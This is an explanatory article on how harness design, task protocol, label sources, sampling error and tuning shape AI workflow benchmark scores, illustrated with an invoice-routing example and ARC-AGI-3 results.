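# Benchmarking AI on workflow tasks when the harness can change and a strong model supplies the answers

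## What a workflow benchmark score is made of

A workflow benchmark is a set of office or technical jobs that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Each job, or workflow task, takes several steps and ends in a deliverable that a colleague or customer can use, such as a reviewed contract, a corrected spreadsheet, or an invoice in the right queue. A grading procedure marks the results, and the score is usually the share of tasks that the system passed. The score depends on the model, the software around the model, the tasks and how the benchmark presents them, and the answers that count as correct. A change in any one of these can change the score, though people tend to read it as a fact about the model alone.

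Existing suites differ widely in their tasks. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday requests to AI agents, describes two of them. TheAgentCompany has 175 tasks inside a simulated software company, and AutomationBench has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated apps, with misleading records among the genuine ones. Such suites differ from exam-style tests because their steps depend on each other, so a wrong supplier number at the second step can ruin the fifth. *DeliverBench* (2026), which consists of multi-stage professional projects, stresses that later operations in a workflow build on earlier results, so a system has to find information, make decisions and change records in a coherent order.

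Suppose a firm has 2,000 supplier invoices and wants software that routes each one to "pay" or "query", where "query" means someone in accounts should check it. The firm tests several systems, and between tests its engineers may freely edit the software around the models. Nobody has time to label all the invoices by hand, so the firm runs the largest model it can buy on them and counts that model's answers as correct. The model labels 1,600 invoices "pay" and 400 "query".

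### One run, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a purchase ledger. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its prompts, gives it tools and memory, checks its output and determines when to stop. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) similarly defines an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

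*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An invoice router would run much the same way.

| Step | What happens | Model or harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put instructions, tool descriptions and the invoice into a prompt | Harness |
| 2 | Read the prompt and request a tool, say a supplier lookup | Model |
| 3 | Run the lookup and append the result to the prompt | Harness |
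| 4 | Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the purchase order, and so on | Both |
| 5 | Stop requesting tools and answer "pay" or "query" | Model |
| 6 | Check the answer, and perhaps send it back for another try | Harness |
| 7 | End the run and store the result | Harness |

The model proposes actions and the harness carries them out. On long runs, the harness also controls what remains in the model's context. Once a conversation passes a set length, for example, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six responsibilities of the harness: what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop advances, which actions the model can take, what the system stores, and how the system verifies and repairs the work.

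*TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' failures back to their causes, describes an agent that mishandles a $45,000 invoice. Company policy requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000, but the written procedure that the agent follows still has an older threshold. The agent looks up the supplier and finds it approved and low-risk. The same record has a field marking the supplier for procurement review, but the procedure never mentions that field for invoices of this size, and the agent ignores it. The agent then matches the amount to a purchase order and accepts the match, although procurement hasn't yet approved that order. A better model might have acted on that field, and a corrected procedure would have helped any model. If the procedure had come from the task's own folder instead of a prompt written by an engineer, the fault would lie with the tasks and not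 the harness.

Engineers also use "harness" for the software that runs the benchmark. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the evaluation harness. It hands out tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades, while the agent harness lets a model act. From here on, "harness" alone means the agent harness. The guide also says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model working together, which is its most important point for reading scores.

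### Tasks and their protocol

A benchmark's protocol is how it presents its tasks: the file layout, formats, tool names, feedback and budgets. (NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an intergovernmental network, uses the term more broadly to include scoring.) For the firm, the protocol determines whether an invoice arrives as a scanned page or a row of data, what the supplier lookup is called, and how many lookups a system may make.

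Small gaps in a protocol lower scores. Anthropic gives the example of a task in which an agent must write a script but isn't told where to save it. The tests check one particular location, so the agent can write a perfect script and still fail.

The same guide gives a larger example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so no agent could reproduce their results exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the grading, tasks and harness all changed together, we can't tell from these two scores how much each contributed to the 53-point gain.

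### Where the correct answers come from

Some benchmarks use executable checks, in which a program inspects the state the system left behind. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the check looks for a reservation in the database. AutomationBench grades this way. Such checks are cheap to run and repeatable, but they test only what their writers thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

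The invoice firm's benchmark has the same weakness, because a program that always answers "pay" matches 1,600 of its 2,000 labels and scores 80%. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, includes a real task like the firm's, in which agents must flag supplier invoices that a person should stop and review. Its scoring guards against this weakness by giving plain accuracy only 0.3 of the weight. Another 0.3 goes to the share of truly faulty invoices that the agent catches, and an agent that never flags anything gets zero on that part. Naming the right kind of fault counts for 0.2, and the stated reason, graded by a language model, counts for the last 0.2.

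Human labels are answers that a qualified person gave or confirmed. They suit work where no program can recognise a good result, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and people can disagree about the right answer. Anthropic considers a task sound if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on it. Experts can also judge finished work without a fixed answer. In GDPval, according to *ShellBench*, they compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which.

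The firm scores systems against strong-model labels, which are answers that the largest or best available model produced and that the firm treats as correct. Each system gets an agreement score, the share of items on which it gives the same answer as the labeller, the human or model that supplied the labels. This differs from using a model as a judge, which reads a system's work and grades it, often against a list of criteria, as in the banking, consulting and legal tasks of APEX-Agents. For automated scoring in general, NAAIMES recommends a check against human judgements on a representative sample, which the firm has not done.

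### Pass rates and standard errors

The pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted, so it depends on what counts as a pass. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of productivity agents in simulated workspaces, grades attempts on a scale and counts 0.8 or more as a pass. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 workflow tasks, gives 0.79 to a run that cleans a set of sales data but leaves the reporting incomplete. That run would fail under the 0.8 rule. Repetition also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A system with a 75% chance of passing a task on each attempt will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

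Then there is the luck of the draw. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks it might have contained, and a different 400 invoices would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks with a yes-or-no result, where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks:

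standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. If a system agrees with the firm's labels 90% of the time on 60 invoices, the number that AppSci-Bench holds out, the standard error is 3.9 points and the interval runs from about 82% to 98%. With the same agreement on 400 invoices, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. On all 2,000, the standard error is 0.7 points.

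The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and often they aren't. If fifty invoices come from one supplier with a peculiar layout, a system may get them all right or all wrong, so they amount to far fewer than fifty observations. Miller found that correcting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. But the correction can also make almost no difference. The 84 tasks of *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, share only 11 game worlds, yet results within a world were practically uncorrelated. Repeated attempts at the same task are more clearly dependent. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* they had a correlation of 0.48, so running each of 400 invoices five times does not give 2,000 independent observations.

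When comparing two systems, it helps to run both on the same tasks and look at the difference task by task, since many of the same invoices will be hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives a rule of thumb from a very large number of such comparisons: the standard error of the difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. Two systems near 90% on the same 400 invoices would then have to differ by about 3 points for chance to be a poor explanation. Small benchmarks require much larger differences. For a coding test of 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right, Wang puts the threshold at 8 points with task-by-task comparison and 11 without it. Combining task-by-task comparison with averaging over repeated attempts lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. With its 84 tasks, *OpenGameEval* can reliably detect a difference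 of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models.

The formula does not account for wrong labels, so if the labeller is mistaken, a sample of 2,000 invoices gives the firm a narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Tuning, validation and held-out tasks

Harness tuning means changing the harness, by hand or automatically, in response to benchmark results. It introduces a bias that the standard error also misses. Suppose the engineers try 20 versions of the harness on the same 400 invoices, and all 20 have a true score of 90%. If chance affected each version's score independently, the best of them would score nearly 93% on average. The inflation is probably smaller because the versions share their invoices, but choosing the best version still inflates the reported score.

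The usual remedy is to split the tasks. The firm might give its engineers 1,200 invoices to study and tune the system on, and use another 400, the validation set, to choose among the finished candidates. It keeps the last 400, the held-out tasks, from everyone and everything that tunes the system, including automatic optimisers, and uses them only for the final measurement. NAAIMES suggests similar proportions, with 20% to 30% of items kept for the final evaluation, and calls reporting results on the tuning data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that keeps test data away from developers altogether, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

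A held-out set proves more when it differs more from the rest of the data. *AppSci-Bench* keeps every example of several fault types out of the material available for building, so an agent's builder has to find out the rule by asking the simulated customer. The firm's 400 held-out invoices are an easier test because they are a random sample of the same 2,000. A shortcut that exploits a convention common to all the tasks would work on them just as well as on the rest.

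### Two questions about the same gain

After a month of edits, the firm's agreement score on the tuning invoices rises from 90% to 94%. The system may have become better at routing invoices, or it may only have come to fit this test. It may also agree with the largest model more often without being right more often.

The second question remains unanswered even if the whole gain reappears on the held-out invoices. Suppose the largest model mislabels 5% of those invoices. With only two possible answers, a system that disagrees with a wrong label is right. The old system, at 90% agreement, may have disagreed with all the wrong labels, which would make its true accuracy 95%. The new system, at 94% agreement, may have matched all of them, which would make its true accuracy 89%. In that case, accuracy would have fallen by six points even though agreement rose by four.

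## Two views on the harness: freeze it for all models, or let each model use the best one found

The firm's engineers spent a month editing a harness built around one model. Suppose another vendor releases a new model and the firm wonders whether to switch. The engineers can test the new model in the existing harness unchanged, or they can spend another month fitting a harness to it before testing. The old model may beat the new one in the first test but lose to it in the second.

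Evaluators disagree about which harness to use when comparing models. Some want a frozen harness, meaning one that is fixed in every detail before testing and used for every model. Others want to run each model in the best harness anyone has found for it.

### The case for freezing

If model A scores 80% in one harness and model B scores 75% in another, the five-point gap could come from the models, the harnesses, or how well each harness suits its model. We can't tell which from the two scores alone. If both models run in the same harness, only the model changes.

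Unequal tuning is a more practical worry. Even if the firm gives the new model a month of tuning too, its engineers will build the second harness with what they learnt about supplier invoices from the first. On public benchmarks, people do far more tuning for famous models than for obscure ones, and a vendor knows tricks for its own model that outsiders don't. So a comparison that lets each model use its best harness partly measures how much work went into each harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning to the test and makes direct comparison difficult.

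Implementations of a benchmark differ even when there is hardly any harness. GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so an evaluator has little to decide beyond the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The four implementations that Epoch AI compared give the model different instructions and have different default temperatures (0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1 in one). These differences had little effect on scores on this test. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The standard error on 198 questions is about 3 points, and scores varied just as much when Epoch reran a single implementation.

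The choice of harness matters much more with agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs real software, switching the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points, according to Epoch AI, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. A score on 500 independent tasks has a standard error of at most about 2.2 points, so luck probably doesn't explain gaps that large. These are the widest gaps rather than typical ones, though, and both models date from 2025.

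Comparisons under equal conditions used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reviewed earlier work on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models on their list in the same harness. They then ran the comparisons themselves, testing nine models on the nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000.

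Part of the project compared specialised harnesses, each written for one benchmark, with a generalist harness that used the same tools and prompts everywhere. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If the two harnesses were equally good and the comparisons independent, chance would produce 9 or more wins about 7% of the time and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time, so the SWE-bench result is much stronger evidence. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so a buyer's choice between them depends on cost as well as score.

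Kapoor and colleagues discarded a third comparison, on the airline tasks of τ-bench, because the specialised harness included actual benchmark tasks in its worked examples. The harness came from the benchmark's official repository, and they discovered the leak only after they had paid for the runs. Evaluators have to check every harness they use for such faults, so freezing one for all models leaves them only one to check.

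### What an evaluator has to pin

Freezing a harness requires fixing its computing resources as well as its prompt. Agents on coding benchmarks work inside containers, which are isolated computing environments with set limits on memory and processor time, and those limits affect the score.

Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous setups. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the same work, adds that Anthropic tried six resource allowances. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, it helped agents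 solve tasks they had failed before. A generous allowance can therefore change what the benchmark tests, even when the model and harness stay the same.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted Anthropic's approach. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then picked a reasonable setting that did not affect the final results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0.

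Containers are one of several things to hold fixed. The table lists the main ones, each with a case in which it caused trouble.

| What to pin | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The AssistantBench benchmark told agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, while the harness told them to answer and set a flag. Some returned an explanation, which counted as an answer (Kapoor and colleagues). |
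| Tools | In eight cases, agents with web access found the benchmark's own answers online (Kapoor and colleagues). |
| Software versions | OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for two models, which broke several harnesses (Kapoor and colleagues). |
| Sampling and reasoning effort | Some agent tools adjust how long a model reasons, in ways the evaluator can neither see nor correct (Epoch AI). |
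| Budgets | Some providers cut answers off below the length limit they advertise (Epoch AI). |
| Container resources | The allowance alone moved scores by up to 6 points (ZenML). |
| API provider | The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one (Epoch AI). |

The API provider, the company whose servers run the model, is the hardest of these to hold fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that resellers may serve differently compressed versions of a model under the same name. An evaluator can record the provider and the date, but can't stop the provider from changing the model.

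Using the same provider for every model isn't quite fair either. When Epoch AI ran open models through many providers, it found that they served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Some providers returned empty or truncated replies, which Epoch counted as failures in this test. New models, which people most want to compare, are also the most likely to lose points because of bugs in a provider's service.

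### A common harness is not a neutral one

A shared harness is fair only if it suits every model equally well. Kapoor and colleagues tried two harnesses on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, a browser automation framework, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Freezing either harness for all models would have favoured one vendor, perhaps without the evaluator knowing it.

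The Terminal-Bench 2.1 results listed by Snorkel AI show the same thing with older models. In Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. When each model ran in its own vendor's harness, Opus led 68.9% to 65.8%. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but Gemini no longer had a clear lead.

Defenders of freezing can reasonably respond by freezing several harnesses and running every model in each. This crossed design can separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, but it costs several times as much to run. Using it also means giving up the claim that one score in one frozen harness can represent the model.

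Some changes are unavoidable even for someone who wants to freeze the harness for all models. Kapoor and colleagues connected harnesses to models with software called LiteLLM, which couldn't yet handle GPT-5's reasoning when the model came out, so leaving the setup unchanged would have meant testing GPT-5 without proper support for it. They fixed many such bugs and rewrote agents that only worked with particular models.

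Freezing the harness still allows some repairs. A sensible rule is to fix any fault that would hinder a model on almost any task, such as a prompt that loses its last paragraph or a tool that crashes, and to rerun the affected tasks. Adding advice about particular tasks is tuning, because it puts the engineer's knowledge into the score. For example, the firm's engineers are tuning if they notice that the new model keeps missing a supplier's odd date format and add a hint about it. Some changes are hard to classify as either a repair or a hint, such as an instruction to check every figure twice, which may help with invoices but exhaust the budget on longer jobs.

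### The case for a free harness

The firm wants a working invoice router and will never use a model without a harness. If the new model routes invoices better in its own harness, its score in the old one is a poor guide to how well the firm's router could work.

A company that trains models, by contrast, wants to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, and a fixed harness isolates that difference. Epoch AI similarly considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. But it thinks evaluators have to use leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out what the most advanced systems can do, although this makes results harder to reproduce.

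Cost is another reason for buyers to look at whole systems. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $171 to run GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, and the scores were two points apart. Most firms would choose based on the ninefold difference in price, which a table of models in one harness would not show.

Safety testing gives a different reason to let each model use the best harness found. An evaluator who asks whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what it can do with good tools and clever prompts, because attackers will try many of both. Failure in a clumsy harness doesn't prove that the model is safe. Underestimating the model is the dangerous error here, so it makes sense to put real effort into getting its best performance.

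Vendors also build models and harnesses together, so a common harness may lack features that a model learnt to rely on in training. But the vendor's harness isn't always the best one available. In Snorkel AI's list, Gemini 3 Pro scored 8 points lower in Google's own command-line tool than in Terminus 2. Testing each model in its vendor's harness is a useful way to compare products, but it may still underrate a model.

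A free search also has no natural end, so the best harness found depends on how many people looked and for how long. Picking the best of many candidates inflates the score, for the reasons given earlier. Automatic tuning, in which software rewrites the harness and keeps what works, makes the search easier but doesn't make it more equal across models.

A tuned harness may also fit only the tasks its builders had seen. The Decoder reported an example from testing with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game environment the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two environments are a very small sample, but the first score clearly doesn't measure how well the model learns new games.

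### ARC-AGI-3, where both views have a score

ARC-AGI-3 is useful here, though it isn't a workflow test, because the nonprofit behind it, the ARC Prize Foundation, has published results for the same models in two harnesses, after a public argument about which was right. A model sees a grid of colours and chooses from a few actions, without being told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people took to complete the same levels, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

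When it launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard allowed no custom harnesses and gave every model the same system prompt. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built a system around it. Scores were very low. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

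OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the earlier, lower scores to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost its record of the earliest moves.

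OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and condense long conversations, a step the company calls compaction. When OpenAI reran the public games with both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder described a further dispute about whether that approach was fair, because it may have relied on an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features of Claude's interface. If so, the harness put some models at a disadvantage even though all of them used it.

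ARC Prize tries to give AI systems the same test as the people who set the human baseline, so that neither has extra information or strategy. But a person who plays one of these games remembers why they made the last move, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning takes away something that every human player had. ARC Prize can fairly answer that the model may write notes to itself, and that deciding what to write down is part of the skill. The standard prompt didn't always make this clear. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the default prompt that explicitly invites a model to carry information forward. The standard harness has therefore changed, and scores from before and after don't come from quite the same test.

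Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further than OpenAI in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same model has therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games, with no change to its weights.

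To get the 95%, Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Such retries raise a score even when nothing else improves, since a system that wins a game half the time will win at least one of two attempts 75% of the time. Anyone who builds a harness also has access to the public games. Still, retries can't plausibly account for a rise from 38% to 95%, and Schema is good evidence that a great deal of ability went unused with the standard harness.

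ARC Prize now reports two numbers, one for each harness in its testing policy. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses each provider's own context features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. The policy requires a label on each result.

The first big test of this arrangement was GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that score for the adapter at the "high" reasoning setting, and 62.7% for the standard harness at the maximum setting. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the harness's effect varies with the reasoning setting, even for one model on one benchmark. At maximum, the standard harness scored 62.7% and the adapter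 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. At "low", they scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a gap of about 80 points.

In the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how long it reasoned before each move. It ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six reasoning settings, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. A plausible reason is that a model that keeps its reasoning can build on earlier work, while one that loses it must redo that work at every move and so needs to reason longer. ARC Prize also found that adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games solved in both harnesses.

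The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in attributing Astra's 99.9% to the harness alone. Astra needed the adapter to reach that score, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same kind of help, retained reasoning and compaction. Sol played the public games and Astra played hidden ones, so the comparison is loose, but the choice of games is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

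### Which of the November scores can we compare?

By November 2026, three companies had models that scored close to the top in the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores below and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness, but it is presumably the adapter because Fable's standard score is much lower.

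| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores in the standard column can be compared with each other because all three models used the same minimal interface. Fable leads Astra there by about 11 points, but the size of that lead is uncertain. ARC Prize runs each test once, without averaging, and it mentioned 55 games in its hidden test set when it tested Claude Opus 4.8. On 55 games, the standard error of a score near 70% could be as much as 6 points, so the lead might be partly due to luck.

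The adapter column is also a valid comparison of models together with their providers' context features. But it barely separates the three models, which are all near the ceiling and within 3 points of each other. Fable and Argon are almost level there but 31 points apart in the standard harness. That is a large difference for someone studying how well a model decides what to remember, but a buyer who will run both models with their providers' features can treat them as equals on this kind of game.

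Each row shows how much the change of harness affected one model's score, provided that the reasoning setting was the same. The gain is about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and nearly 48 for Argon.

Diagonal comparisons, which change both the model and the harness, are invalid. Comparing Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would put OpenAI's model 19 points ahead, but when both models use the same harness, it trails in one and leads by 2 points in the other. A reader could make the same mistake across time, because ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column, and the difference looks like two months of progress in models. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain and is the figure to quote for the models.

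Unequal budgets also spoil comparisons, though less visibly. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but the GPT-6 Astra runs it published cost between $17,332 and almost $50,000. If another model had to stop at the limit, the two models would not have had the same test, even with the same harness.

### What each view claims to measure

Scores from a frozen harness show how models compare under stated conditions, such as whether Fable did better than Astra with a particular interface, set of tools and budget. Concluding that Fable is the better model requires assuming that the order would hold in other harnesses, and the results from Online Mind2Web show that it can change. This is why some researchers want every published score to come with a full description of its harness.

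When the harness isn't fixed, a score is meant to show what a model can do with help. If the harness is a product on sale, the score describes what a customer gets, at least until the vendor's next update. If the harness was chosen through a long search, the score is best read as a minimum, because someone may find a better one, as Schema's builders did within weeks of GPT-5.6 Sol's release. That reading also requires tasks that weren't used in the search, since a harness fitted to the test can score far above what the system would achieve elsewhere.

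For the invoice firm, the choice depends on what it plans to do with the winner. If it plans to keep its current harness and only swap the model, it should freeze that harness and run both models in it. If it plans to buy a vendor's finished product, it should test the whole product and count its cost. If it plans to rebuild the harness around whichever model it picks, it should give each candidate the same engineering time, tuning invoices and number of attempts, then test both on invoices that weren't used to tune either harness.

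## Two views on the answers: a strong model's outputs as labels, or human labels

The invoice firm will score each system by how often it agrees with the largest model the firm could buy, whichever harness the firm chooses. Some evaluators find that good enough for most purposes. Others insist on human labels, because a system can agree with the model and still pay the wrong invoice.

### How a model produces labels

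The firm used the simplest method, which was to run the best model once on every item and keep the answers. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) did much the same on a larger scale, but with a smaller model. GPT-5 Mini wrote 57,750 engineering questions and their reference answers, and GPT-5.1 then rated the quality of a random tenth.

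A single answer may be a fluke, so another method is to ask the model several times and keep the most frequent answer. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchMaker, a generator in which a model writes a multiple-choice question with its answer, then answers the question several times. If its most frequent answer differs from the original one, the model compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one.

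Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) tested such methods against expert labels in *CancerGUIDE*. The task is to read a lung cancer patient's notes and trace the patient's path through the US treatment guidelines to a recommendation. For the self-consistency labels, each model answered every case ten times. If agreement among the answers passed 0.9, the most frequent answer became the label, and otherwise the case counted as a failure. Each model was therefore scored against its own labels, so its score largely measured how often it gave the same answer. For the cross-model labels, Unell and colleagues kept a case only if at least two models produced exactly the same path, and scored every model against that path.

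The better self-consistency method ranked eight model configurations in nearly the same order as the oncologists' labels did. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88, and the scores were typically about 8 percentage points off. Pooling answers across models didn't improve the ranking and made the scores less accurate.

The correlation of 0.88 is decent evidence that consistency can identify a weak model, but little evidence that it can rank close competitors. On the oncologists' labels, seven of the eight configurations chose the right treatment in 30% to 36% of cases, with standard errors of about 4 points, so even the expert labels barely separate them. The eighth, Llama 3.3, chose correctly in 11%. Consistency is also more informative for some models than for others. For most of them, answers that came up more often were clearly more likely to be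 right, but for DeepSeek-R1 the correlation was only 0.13 for treatments and was negative for paths.

A model can also judge between other models. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven existing benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models and flagged items on which more capable models were less likely to match the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. To measure how often the flags were right, they needed a verdict on each item, but they considered human review of roughly 20,000 items impractical.

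Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 instead. It was given up to three models' arguments for the official answer and up to three for the main alternative, and was told to judge the reasoning and ignore its own preferences. It then classed the official label as correct, wrong, a matter of taste or unsure. By these verdicts, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Land and Bikel call the verdicts weak labels, because GPT-5.4 may favor the same answers as the strong models whose disagreement flagged the items. They also read the most suspicious items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended an official answer when the choice was a matter of taste.

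### Labelling and grading are different jobs

In all these methods a model decides what the right answer is. Models also grade other systems' work, which is a separate job, and people often confuse the two. An early paper on model graders, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), already distinguished grading with a reference solution from grading without one. For the invoice firm, the three practices would look like this:

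| Practice | Example | Who decides what is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the reference answer | The largest model labels an invoice "query", and a program checks whether each system did the same | The model |
| A model grades against a human reference | An accountant notes what is wrong with the invoice, and a model checks whether a system's explanation matches | The accountant, provided the model follows the note |
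| A model grades with no reference | A model reads the invoice and a system's explanation, and gives a mark | The model |

In the ERI benchmark, GPT-5 Mini wrote the reference answers and three other models graded answers against them. Unell and colleagues graded by having a program, rather than a model, compare the paths, because a model's random variation would have added noise to the comparison.

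A human reference helps a model grader only if the grader follows it. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that graders with reference answers showed no significant tendency to favour their own output, and could correctly grade questions they had got wrong themselves. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the reference with a different answer and told the grader to go by it. Even strong graders often failed when the new reference contradicted what they had learnt in training. The swapped answers were artificial and sometimes implausible, so real references should cause less trouble. Still, human labels are most useful on items the model would have got wrong, and a model grader is more likely to overrule them on those items.

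A grader without a reference answer relies on its own knowledge and whatever material it gets. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tests an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, compares GPT-5.4's marks with human ones. GPT-5.4 had the relevant policy text and a marking scheme from 0 to 2. Its average mark for correctness was 1.44, and the human raters' was 1.24. Agreement on individual answers was slight, with a kappa of 0.14 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On whether answers stuck to the policy text, the two averages were almost identical but kappa was still only 0.40, so similar averages can hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers.

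The information a grader is given may matter more than the choice of grader model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports this result for three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. A reference answer helped on questions with one right answer. But on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the grader the original article. A good summary can be written in many ways, and a grader shown only one may mark down the others. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluations either take the grader's verdicts as true or apply rough fixes, without modelling how often the grader is wrong.

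### The case for a strong model's labels

The most obvious argument for using a model's outputs as labels is price. BenchMaker, using the small model GPT-4o mini, produced each question for half a cent in about 23 seconds. Twelve models' scores on one generated test correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, an established exam-style benchmark. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 generated questions by hand and found three with wrong labels and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5%.

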